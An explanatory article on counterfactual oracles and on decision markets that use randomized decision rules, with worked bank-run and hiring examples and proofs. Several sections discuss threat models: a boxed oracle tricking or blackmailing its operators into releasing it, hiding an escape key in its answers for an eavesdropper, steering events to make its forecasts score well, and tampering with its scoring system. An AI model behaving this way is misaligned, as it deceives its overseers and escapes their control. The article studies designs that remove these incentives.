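# Counterfactual Oracles and the Randomized Decision Rules of Decision Markets

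## Why does rewarding accuracy fail when people act on the forecast?

A counterfactual oracle is a design for an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the system's answer, and an automatic process rewards the system according to how well the answer matches what later happens. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the design as a way to get useful predictions from a very capable system without giving it a reason to manipulate its readers.

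Economists and computer scientists had already met a related problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each possible action and a decision maker uses the forecasts to pick one. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that such a market can strictly reward honesty only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Paying forecasters for accuracy works well until somebody acts on the forecast. Counterfactual oracles try to fix this by hiding answers at random, and decision markets try to fix it by picking actions at random.

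In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Part of its appeal is political. An early paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that groups with opposed values would each want a different autonomous AI, but would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The remaining problem is to find a reward that produces accurate answers.

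### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. The forecaster states a probability q, the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is −(y − q)². It is often easier to use the squared error, (y − q)², which the forecaster tries to keep low.

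The proof that honesty is optimal takes two lines. If the event has probability p, the expected squared error of the report q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so no other report does as well as the honest one.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the same split and identify p(1 − p) as the variance of the outcome. This variance measures how hard the event is to predict. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always gets a squared error of 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of an unskilled predictor.

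Developers now train language models on this score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reward for each question is minus the squared error of its stated probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward with live questions and real outcomes, as does *AlphaBet* (2026) in its main experiments. Because the reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome, a model gets the same reward for causing an event as for foreseeing it.

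That makes no difference as long as p stays fixed while q varies, as the two-line proof assumes. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, writing that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event. According to Boeken and colleagues, most later work on scoring rules assumes the same.

### The bank example

A forecast is performative if it changes the chance of the event it describes because people act on it. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing it (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Economists knew about this effect long before it had this name. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability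 of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the debate from there.

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast of its failure. If a forecaster publishes the probability q, depositors react, and the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0 calms depositors and lowers the risk to 0.1, while a forecast of 1 starts a run and raises it to 0.9. These numbers are invented, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linear form in its simulations.

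With p = 0.1 + 0.8q, the two parts of the expected squared error become

(q − p)² = (0.2q − 0.1)² = 0.01 − 0.04q + 0.04q²

p(1 − p) = (0.1 + 0.8q)(0.9 − 0.8q) = 0.09 + 0.64q − 0.64q²

and their sum is 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

| Published forecast q | Chance of failure p | Error from misreporting, (q − p)² | Unpredictability, p(1 − p) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
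| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A self-consistent forecast is one that is still correct after its announcement. Here it must satisfy q = 0.1 + 0.8q, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. A forecaster who truthfully tells depositors 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, the same as a forecaster with no skill. This is the highest possible expected error, so announcing any other probability would improve the forecaster's score.

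The best reports are 0 and 1, which tie with an error of 0.10. Reporting 1 raises the bank's chance of failure to 90%, from 20% if the forecaster had said nothing, but a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has no reason to avoid it. A slightly stronger panic would break the tie. If a forecast of 1 led to failure with probability 0.91, the error at 1 would drop to 0.09, and reporting 1 would become the single best policy even though it would probably ruin the bank.

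A forecaster who announces certain failure misstates the probability by only 0.1, because the bank fails nine times in ten after that announcement. Anyone comparing past forecasts with past outcomes would find a fairly good record. A good record therefore does not show that the forecaster did not influence the outcome.

The result in this example depends heavily on the slope of 0.8. For any straight-line reaction with slope a, the coefficient of q² in the expected error is 1 − 2a. When a is above one half, the coefficient is negative, the curve bends as the bank's does, and the best report is always 0 or 1. With weaker influence, the best report can lie between 0 and 1, but it still exaggerates. It is farther from 50% than the true probability is, by the slope times the report's own distance from 50%. If the slope is 0.25 and the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, the best report is 0.65, and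 the event then has a probability of about 0.61. This distortion is mild, and many real forecasts probably have even less influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the quadratic score. For each rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast where some other report scores higher, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence. When the world's reaction to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at the edges of the probability range. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the highest-scoring report and the true distribution was 0.10. Chan (2022) had already found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that strictly proper rules fail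 to deter experts from this kind of manipulation on yes-or-no questions.

A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule under which the forecaster's best report is as close to the truth as they like. But the stakes become very uneven, so the same small error might cost a forecaster a few cents near one probability and millions near another. They also prove that no proper rule can bring the best report that close to the truth when there are three or more outcomes.

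The bank example has a single self-consistent forecast, but other cases have none or several. Boeken and colleagues describe policy makers who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. If distancing always prevents the wave and the wave always comes without it, no forecast is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a different bank run, in which the outcome's probability is a curved function of the forecast. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster limited to self-consistent answers would still have to choose among them, and because 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected error, the score gives it no reason to pick the calm outcome over the run. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to this freedom of choice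 and would have the oracle report a set of values instead.

### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Suppose that the forecast of the bank's failure matters only because a regulator reads it and decides whether to guarantee deposits. The regulator can then avoid the difficulty by asking for two forecasts, one of how likely failure is with the guarantee and one of how likely it is without. Hudson (2024) observes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecast affects the outcome through the reaction to it, so a forecast that already names the reaction is no longer performative. Boeken and colleagues add the condition that the forecast must affect the outcome only through the named action. In their Covid-19 case, "many cases without distancing, few with it" stays correct whatever the policy makers do.

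The regulator now needs a decision rule, which is a function from the forecasts it receives to the probability of taking each action. "Always take the action with the lowest forecast chance of failure" is a decision rule that gives every other action a probability of zero. A decision rule has full support if it gives every available action a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts are. For example, the regulator could follow the forecasts 95% of the time and otherwise pick from all the available actions at random.

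Paying for accuracy fails in a new way when the decision rule lacks full support, meaning that some actions have no chance of being chosen. The regulator sees only the outcome of the action it takes, so it can never check the forecasts for the others. An expert can therefore gain by giving an action a falsely bad forecast, if this leads the regulator to reject the action and leaves the forecast untested. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager choosing between two developers.

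These are separate failures. The bank's forecaster changes the probability that the forecast should match, while the regulator's expert doesn't change the probabilities for each action, only which of them anyone gets to observe.

### Why the incentive worried safety researchers

A forecaster can exploit the bank only if it knows roughly how depositors will respond to each number it might publish. Most human pundits don't know this, but a system that predicts people very well would, so the incentive becomes more dangerous as the oracle becomes more useful.

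Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the extreme case of a perfectly boxed AI, which can influence the world only through its answers. A sufficiently skilled system might still use those answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more control. In their model, at least one possible answer eventually leads to the oracle's release, and release brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle gives that answer. They choose these pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe in the worst case will be safe in easier ones, and they concede that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. The early evidence was thin. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the boxed AI, persuaded gatekeepers with ten dollars at stake to release him in three out of five attempts.

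The forecaster in the bank example has no plan to escape and no aim beyond a good score, yet it may still ruin the bank. Hudson explains that under strictly proper scoring rules, expected scores are higher when outcomes are closer to certain, so an oracle that maximises its score gains by making the world more predictable. In the extreme case, as Hudson notes from earlier work, dead people are much easier to predict than living ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for an oracle whose answers people always read are those where an answer can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. The bank question is one of these, because the bank's probability of failure is 0.2 if the forecaster says nothing and 0.9 if it forecasts 1.

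There is a decent argument that ordinary training would not teach a real system to do this. Suppose the bank's forecaster publishes 0.2, and its developers see that such banks fail 26% of the time and retrain it to say 0.26. The failure rate moves to about 0.31, they retrain again, and the forecasts creep towards 0.5. Each round of training fits the forecast to outcomes it treats as given, and never compares the scores of different announcements. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. The forecaster ends up honest, but its forecast has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 and the bank's chance of failure has risen with it.

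Hudson lists ways the incentive could still arise. A model might search internally over possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep only the models with the best records, which favours models whose forecasts happen to come true for the wrong reason. A model that learned only from historical data might behave differently once its answers have effects. And future developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual correction of errors. None of this demonstrates that a model has acquired the incentive. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, nevertheless treat the danger as real enough to demand a training process in which the effects of a published prediction never serve as a reward and never influence which future predictors the developers select.

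## How does a counterfactual oracle work?

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's protocol for a counterfactual oracle, a user named Alice asks a question to an oracle inside a sealed computer system called the box. An episode consists of one question and its answer, and runs as follows.

1. Alice specifies a quantity F that will take a definite value later, such as a company's profit next year, and a source from which an automatic system can read that value. For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
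2. The oracle gives an answer, o, which stays inside the box for now.
3. A random draw decides whether the erasure event, E, happens. Its probability is the erasure rate, ε, which is low.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle immediately gets a reward of zero and the episode ends. Only then does Alice read the answer.
5. If E happens, the answer never leaves the box. The automatic system waits for the value of F, compares it with the stored answer, and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Then the episode ends.

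Most episodes end at step 4, so Alice can use most of the answers. In that step, the oracle receives its reward of zero before she sees the answer, so nothing she does afterwards can change the reward.

### Why the best answer is the honest one

Armstrong and O'Rorke write the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. Read episodes contribute nothing, so the expected reward of an answer is the probability of erasure times the expected score in erased episodes. With 𝔼 for an expected value,

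𝔼(R | o) = P(E | o) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o).

The answer o appears three times on the right, and the design removes two of these appearances. The random draw does not depend on the answer, so P(E | o) is just ε. And in an erased episode nobody reads the answer, so it cannot influence F:

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E).

The case for the design rests on this equation. Write μ for 𝔼(F | E), the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. Under the quadratic score, −(F − o)², the expected reward becomes

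−ε · [(o − μ)² + Var(F | E)].

The variance of F in erased episodes does not depend on o either, for the same reason, so the oracle does best by reporting o = μ. In the bank example, by contrast, the variance depended on the forecast.

The argument works for many other scoring rules. Armstrong and O'Rorke build theirs from a strictly convex function g, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and set

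S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

This score is the height at F of the tangent to the curve at o. Its average over erased episodes is the tangent's height at μ. A tangent to such a curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so the oracle gets the highest average score by setting o equal to μ.

The erasure rate multiplies every answer's expected reward by the same number, so any rate above zero leaves the best answer unchanged. A lower rate reduces how much expected reward the oracle loses by giving a bad answer, and it slows the oracle's learning. At a rate of 1%, Alice has to ask about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored ones.

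The oracle must also be unable to influence or predict the draw. The quadratic score is never above zero, so the reward of exactly zero for an episode that people read is the highest possible, and an oracle that could influence the draw would try to avoid erasure. Under a rule with positive scores, it would try to cause erasure. An oracle that could only predict the draw would have no reason to answer well in the episodes that people read, because every answer there earns zero.

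### The answer that would free the oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's pessimistic model, an ordinary oracle gives whichever answer leads to its release. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an earlier draft by Armstrong alone, turns this into a problem about secret messages. The oracle holds a key and gets the maximum reward if an eavesdropper, Eve, learns it. Alice reads the oracle's answers, and Eve sees everything Alice sees. Eve can stand for the part of Alice's own mind that a clever argument might sway. Alice can run automatic checks on an answer before she reads it, but unless the checks are perfect, a capable enough oracle can find a message that passes them and still carries the key.

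Suppose that a counterfactual oracle answers with the key. In a read episode, Eve sees the key only after the oracle has received its score of zero and the episode has ended. In an erased episode, Eve never sees the key, and the automatic system scores it like any other answer. The key is probably a poor forecast, so the oracle scores worse by sending it than by answering honestly, whereas an ordinary oracle in this model gains more from sending the key than from any forecast.

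This holds for a key of any length, so Alice does not have to guess how long a message would need to be to manipulate her. She does have to guess this with the paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which limits the number of possible answers.

The scheme removes only the oracle's motive for sending the key. The oracle can still send it, and Alice would read it if it arrived. The argument also assumes that the oracle pursues only the current episode's reward. An oracle that valued its long-run rewards could send the key in every episode. Alice would probably read it in the first, and the freed oracle could then collect rewards indefinitely. Armstrong and O'Rorke exclude this case by assumption. Designers can define the reward to end with the episode, but a trained system may not pursue exactly the reward they defined.

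### The bank example and other questions

Alice can now ask the counterfactual oracle whether the bank will fail. In an erased episode no depositor sees a forecast, so the bank fails with probability 0.2 whatever the oracle answered. The expected squared error of an answer q is then (q − 0.2)² + 0.16.

| Answer q | Expected squared error if people always read the answer | Expected squared error in erased episodes |
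|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.196 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Forecasting certain failure, which tied for best when depositors always read the forecast, is now the worst option. The oracle reports 0.2. Depositors who read this still react, which raises the bank's chance of failure to 0.26, but the oracle gains nothing from their reaction.

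Alice can ask several questions in one episode. A single erasure event then applies to all the answers, and the reward is the sum of their scores. She can also ask for joint and conditional probabilities.

She can also ask which of several outcomes is the most likely. The oracle names an outcome x and gives its probability, and the automatic system scores that probability according to whether x happens. For this kind of question, Armstrong and O'Rorke require a scoring rule whose function g is increasing as well as convex. An honest report of the probability p has an expected score of g(p), so the oracle does best by naming the outcome with the highest p.

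Suppose that exactly one of three banks will fail, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With g(p) = p², the expected scores for naming these banks are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the expected score for honest reporting is −p(1 − p), or −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the oracle would wrongly name the bank least likely to fail. Both rules reward an honest probability once the oracle has chosen a bank, but the ordinary score also rewards choosing a bank whose outcome is easier to predict.

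The protocol also limits the questions Alice can ask. An automatic system has to find the value of F without help, so a question like "Will this policy turn out well?" needs a precise definition first. Alice could supply part of the value herself, but Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that she would need great discipline to judge the outcome dispassionately in an erased episode. She must also wait for the outcome before asking the same question again, because what she does in the rare erased episodes determines the answers she reads in all the others.

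### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the scheme on 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. In each episode, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the profit of a randomly chosen company. If nobody read the prediction, company number i made its hidden profit of 26 − i, so company A made 25 and company Z made 0. If people read the prediction, the company made 70% of its hidden profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from erased episodes.

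The oracle's error fell to zero in erased episodes. In read episodes, the error started lower and fell for a while, but then levelled off well above zero.

The network's error in read episodes can be calculated from the paper's rules. For a company with a hidden profit of 6, a fully trained network predicts 6. If people read this forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In general, a perfect forecast of the hidden profit is lower than the published profit by 30% of the hidden profit. Over all 26 companies, this gives a mean squared error of about 19.1 in read episodes.

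The same rules explain why the error in read episodes started lower. A network that predicts zero for every company has a mean squared error of 212.5 in erased episodes. In read episodes, the companies make only 70% of their hidden profits after a forecast that low, so the error is about 104.

In the draft version, each company's profit also varies at random around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. No predictor can anticipate that variation, so the lowest possible error in erased episodes is 1 instead of zero. According to the draft, the oracle can never predict a published profit correctly unless the profit is zero. This is true of an oracle that reports the hidden profit, but not of every forecast, as the figure of 10.5 shows.

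The experiment confirms that a network can learn the unread outcome from erased episodes alone, even while people read its other predictions and react to them. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because such a small network does not model its readers or search for an answer that would influence them. The setting would not reward a more capable system for manipulation either. In the bank example, an extreme forecast scored well because it made the outcome more certain. Here, the companies' profits are equally certain after every forecast, so an oracle rewarded in read episodes could get a perfect score just by announcing the self-consistent figure. A harder test would need outcomes that some forecasts make easier to predict than others.

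### Where the idea came from

The idea of discarding a prediction at random is older than the 2017 paper. In 2012, a participant in an online discussion of oracle AI said others had already proposed asking for a prediction that would be accurate if a random event caused everyone to discard it. The participant objected that the oracle can predict that, after people discard its answer, somebody will ask a future copy of it the same question, so the discarded case is not really free of its influence. Armstrong and O'Rorke try to address this problem with a rule against asking again too soon.

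Another participant in that discussion preferred an oracle without the random event. It would calculate what would happen if it returned a blank sheet of paper and what would happen with its involvement. If the two results differed by more than some threshold, it would warn that the reader's reaction might make the prediction inaccurate. Work by Babcock and colleagues on containing advanced AI systems includes a related design, counterfactual disconnection.

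### Prediction without a reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the scheme needed a reward, or whether it would also work with a plain sequence predictor, which predicts the next observation in a series. Armstrong replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that it would work with one.

On some occasions nobody sees the predictor's output, and on those occasions the record of observations gains an extra symbol, e, for erasure. The predictor always makes the prediction that would be best if e came next in the record, whether or not it does. Earlier erasures stay in the record too, so the predictor can learn from them what tends to follow the symbol. If no information leaks out, then

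P(next observation | record, e, prediction)

has the same value whatever the prediction was. This is the equation behind the reward version again, but now it covers the probability of every possible observation, and not only the average.

For the bank, a predictor that assumes erasure gives 0.2. Without that assumption, the only correct prediction is the self-consistent one, 0.5. Armstrong suggests making both predictions and using the gap between them to estimate how much the prediction could manipulate events. Here the gap is 0.3, which would be a useful warning to a bank regulator. The estimate is less dependable when several forecasts are self-consistent. In the curved bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, the gap would depend on whether the predictor gave 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and it might give the one closest to the prediction for the unread case.

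The prediction that assumes erasure is also easier to understand, because it describes what people would have observed if they had not seen the prediction. A self-consistent prediction is circular. It depends on how the world reacts to it, so its value is hard to guess without knowing the world's structure well.

A predictor with a causal model of the world does not need the extra symbol, because it can assume the erasure in its calculation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Armstrong and O'Rorke and suggests asking a non-acting AI system for probabilities on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted.

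### Erased episodes as training data

The system learns from some episodes, and people use its answers from the others. A forum comment, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, describes this as a split between "training" episodes and "use" episodes. Readers with a machine learning background may find the talk of erasure misleading, since this split is the part of the design that matters.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, spells this out. In supervised learning, a system learns to match labels, which are the correct answers to its training questions. For a counterfactual oracle the label is the value of F, and "erasure" simply means that the draw has picked the current episode for training. Dai lists three essential features:

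- The training is supervised. An automatic system measures the distance between the oracle's answer and the label, and the answer has no influence on how the label comes about. People may look at the question while they produce the label, but not at the answer.
- The oracle never stops learning, so it can adjust when the world changes. It may perform very badly while it is still adjusting.
- The training episodes are a random selection of all episodes.

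For the third feature Dai draws on Christiano, whose *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar procedure for a different purpose. Christiano was concerned with systems that learn to imitate human judgments but are trained on data that differ from the cases they handle in use. People can't label every case, but they can label a small random fraction, and it is important that they choose this fraction after the system has responded. If the system cannot predict the choice, its responses in training and in use cannot differ systematically, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must behave well on the rest.

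That guarantee is statistical, and it is weak against rare failures. Suppose an oracle gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand episodes, at random, and the erasure rate is 1%. In 100,000 episodes, it gives about 100 dangerous answers. About one of them falls in an erased episode, where training can correct it, and people read the other 99. The guarantee also covers only the answers, not their consequences. An answer that depositors read can have very different consequences from one that stays in a computer's memory.

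Dai first wrote that self-confirming predictions and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended work) cannot happen if the automatic system is secure. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scoring system is a physical object in the same world as the oracle, so the developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to harm them. Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce their error, and Christiano replied that this method does not push a model towards tampering with the score.

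Dai then changed his mind about part of the claim. A model that sincerely tries to match the label could still succeed by changing the label, if it escaped the box. Developers need a model that tries to match the label while ignoring any influence it might have on the label. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted whether training would reliably produce one.

The same discussion considered the assumption that an oracle pursues only the reward of the current episode. A user called Ofer described a training algorithm that processes one episode at a time but still favours long-term planning. It replaces all the model's parameters with random ones after each failure and leaves them unchanged after each success. A model lasts only if it keeps succeeding, so the models that last will include any that use one episode to arrange success in later ones.

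Ofer later accepted that gradient descent does not work like this, because each step reduces the error of the current episode even if that increases the error of future ones, but he thought the example might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. According to Christiano, most algorithms in use are known to end up, at least roughly, optimising the reward of each episode separately. But Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought ordinary training might still produce a system with longer-term aims, if such a system is simpler or easier to find than one whose aims stop at the end of the episode.

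## Why must a decision market sometimes take an action it expects to be worse?

In a prediction market, people bet on a future event, and the price of the bets serves as a forecast. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which a decision maker opens one prediction market for each available action. For example, a project manager choosing between developers A and B would run one market on whether A would finish the project on time and another on whether B would. After the markets close, the manager compares the forecasts, hires one developer and cancels all bets on the other.

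Because bets on the developer who isn't hired are cancelled, a trader who knows something about developer A earns nothing from it if the manager hires B. The trader therefore has a reason to influence who gets the job. Hanson did not analyse such incentives in his proposal. Othman and Sandholm analysed them in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), for a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success.

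### What a single expert will reveal

Suppose the manager follows this rule and consults only one expert. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, report Othman and Sandholm's finding that no scoring rule can make complete honesty the expert's only best choice, because nobody tests the forecast for the developer who isn't hired. But a suitable scoring rule can get the expert to reveal which developer is better and to give an honest probability for that developer.

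One such rule pays 2q − q² if the new developer finishes on time and −q² otherwise, where q is the forecast for that developer. An expert who believes that the true chance is p then expects to earn

p² − (q − p)².

If the expert believes A has a 70% chance of success and B has an 80% chance, its highest expected score is 0.49 if the manager hires A and 0.64 if the manager hires B. The expert therefore reports 80% for B. It could report 10% or 79% for A and earn the same score, but the manager would still hire B. The rule works because an honest expert's expected score rises with the hired candidate's chance of success. Armstrong and O'Rorke use the same method to get an oracle to name the most likely outcome.

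### Why this fails with several experts

A manager usually wants to hear from more than one expert. In the kind of market Hanson designed, experts report one after another, and each may change the current forecasts. Each expert is paid the score of the new forecasts minus the score of the forecasts they replaced. The manager therefore never pays twice for the same information. Under the quadratic score, an expert who believes p and moves a forecast from r to q expects to earn (r − p)² − (q − p)².

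Chen and colleagues give a numerical example of the manager's problem. The market's current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. The last expert to report believes that the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because it has not improved the forecast for B. If the expert also falsely lowers B to 69%, the manager hires A, the developer the expert considers worse, and the expert can expect to earn (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 for correcting A's forecast.

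In that example the honest report would have confirmed the manager's choice. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give one where it should have reversed it. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, and the market's forecasts of a profit are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks that solar has only a 1/3 chance. An honest correction would switch the company to wind and earn the expert nothing. The expert does better to correct the solar forecast and also claim that wind has no chance at all. The company then invests in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 1/9 for having shown how bad an investment it is. (The paper uses a version of the quadratic score that doubles this to 2/9.)

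Traders can also lie to push a forecast up. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, the market gives two actions 80% and 30%, and a trader believes 80% and 75%. Correcting the second forecast to 75% earns nothing, because the first action still wins. Raising it to 81% makes the second action win, and the trader can expect to earn 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. (Chen and Kash give roughly 0.15, but the score they state yields 0.20.) The trader risks little, because the payment is zero if somebody later makes the first action win again. Another trader with the same beliefs would earn nothing by correcting the forecast to 75%, so the market can get stuck at 81%.

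Chen and Kash trace the failure to subtracting the previous forecast's score from each expert's payment. In an ordinary prediction market, an expert's report cannot change the expected score of the previous forecast, so the subtraction does not affect which report is best for the expert. In a decision market, the report influences which action the decision maker takes, and therefore which of the earlier forecasts is scored. An expert gains by steering the decision maker towards the action whose earlier forecast was furthest from the truth. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule removes this incentive if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

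### Random choice is not enough

Chen and Kash extended the single-expert result to every decision rule, including rules that choose at random, and to any number of outcomes. Write P for the table of forecasts, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, and D_a(P) for the probability that the decision rule gives action a. Their theorem says that a score is proper exactly when, for every action with a chance of being taken, the payment after action a and outcome o has the form

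G(P) − G′(P) : P + G′_{a,o}(P) / D_a(P).

G is a convex function of the whole table, and its value is the expected score of an honest expert. G′ is the table of its slopes, and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This extends Armstrong and O'Rorke's tangent construction for oracles to several actions and adds a division by the probability of the action.

The slope of G must be zero for any action that has no chance of being chosen, so small changes in the forecast for that action cannot matter to the expert. A strictly proper score needs a strictly convex G, and any strictly convex G will work if the decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action some chance. Full support is therefore enough to give a single expert a strict incentive to report honestly.

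A score that is strictly proper for a single expert can still fail in a market. In another of their examples, the manager uses such a score and hires each developer with a probability proportional to the forecast. The forecasts are 80% and 70%, and an expert arrives who agrees with both. The expert's best move is to change both to 75%, which gives it an expected gain of 0.005 but destroys all the information the manager needed. The new forecasts are stable, because the next expert with the same beliefs would leave them there.

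The problem is that the score of the old forecasts divides by the wrong probabilities. It uses the hiring probabilities those forecasts would have produced, 8/15 and 7/15, but after the change the manager hires each developer with probability 1/2. The division therefore no longer cancels the chance that a forecast is tested. Chen and Kash left open whether any randomized decision rule, paired with any score, gives experts good incentives in a market.

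### Dividing by the final probabilities

Chen and colleagues answered yes later in 2011. Their market opens with an initial table of forecasts, which the experts change in turn. When it closes, the decision rule converts the final table into a probability d_a for each action a. The decision maker picks an action at random using these probabilities and waits for the outcome. Each expert then receives the score of their own table minus the score of the table they replaced.

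This score is a decision scoring rule, so it may depend on the forecasts, the outcome, the action taken, and the probabilities d. The market is strictly proper if an expert always expects an honest report to earn the most, even when a false report would change the final probabilities.

Theorem 1 is that every decision rule with full support has a score that makes the market strictly proper. The proof constructs one. Take any strictly proper scoring rule s for ordinary forecasts, and divide it by the probability of the action that the decision maker took:

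S = s(o, P_a) / d_a.

An expert with beliefs Q then has an expected score of

Σ_a d_a Σ_o Q_{a,o} · s(o, P_a) / d_a = Σ_a Σ_o Q_{a,o} · s(o, P_a).

The expected score multiplies the score for action a by d_a, the probability that the decision maker takes that action, but the scoring rule also divides by d_a, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum of the expected scores from separate prediction markets, one for each action, as if the decision maker could try every action and observe every result. Reporting honestly is best in each of these markets, so it is best overall. The sum doesn't depend on the final probabilities, so an expert gains nothing by changing them.

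Suppose the manager now hires the developer with the higher forecast with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. The expert can still either report 70% and 80% honestly or report 70% and 69%.

| How the manager hires and pays | Expected payment for honesty | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the better-looking developer, ordinary score | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hires at 95% and 5%, ordinary score | 0.0005 | 0.0089 |
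| Hires at 95% and 5%, score divided by the probability | 0.01 | −0.0021 |

In the last row, the expert earns 0.01 for improving the forecast for A, however likely A is to get the job. Lowering the forecast for B from 80% to 69% loses the expert 0.11² = 0.0121, because the manager might hire B and discover the error. The middle row shows that random hiring achieves little without the division.

In the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the score on the marked question by its chance. A student's expected total is then the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

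### Why no action can have a probability of zero

Theorem 2 is the converse. If the decision rule lacks full support, no score can make the market strictly proper. The 2014 article has the simpler of the two published proofs, and readers can follow it using only the manager's case.

Suppose the manager hires B with probability zero if the market closes at a certain table of forecasts. Two experts who report earlier both expect the market to close at this table. They have the same beliefs about A, but one gives B an 80% chance of finishing on time and the other gives B 30%. Each expert calculates a report's expected score by multiplying the chance that the manager hires each developer by the expected score in that case, then adding the results. The term for B is zero, and the term for A is the same for both experts because they agree about A. Every report therefore has the same expected score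 for both, so a report that is best for one is best for the other.

A strictly proper score would have to make 80% the first expert's only best report for B, and 30% the second's. The same report would have to be best for both, so no strictly proper score exists. The proof holds whatever the size or form of the payments. Even a promise of a million dollars for an accurate forecast of B would be worth nothing to an expert who knows that B will never get the job.

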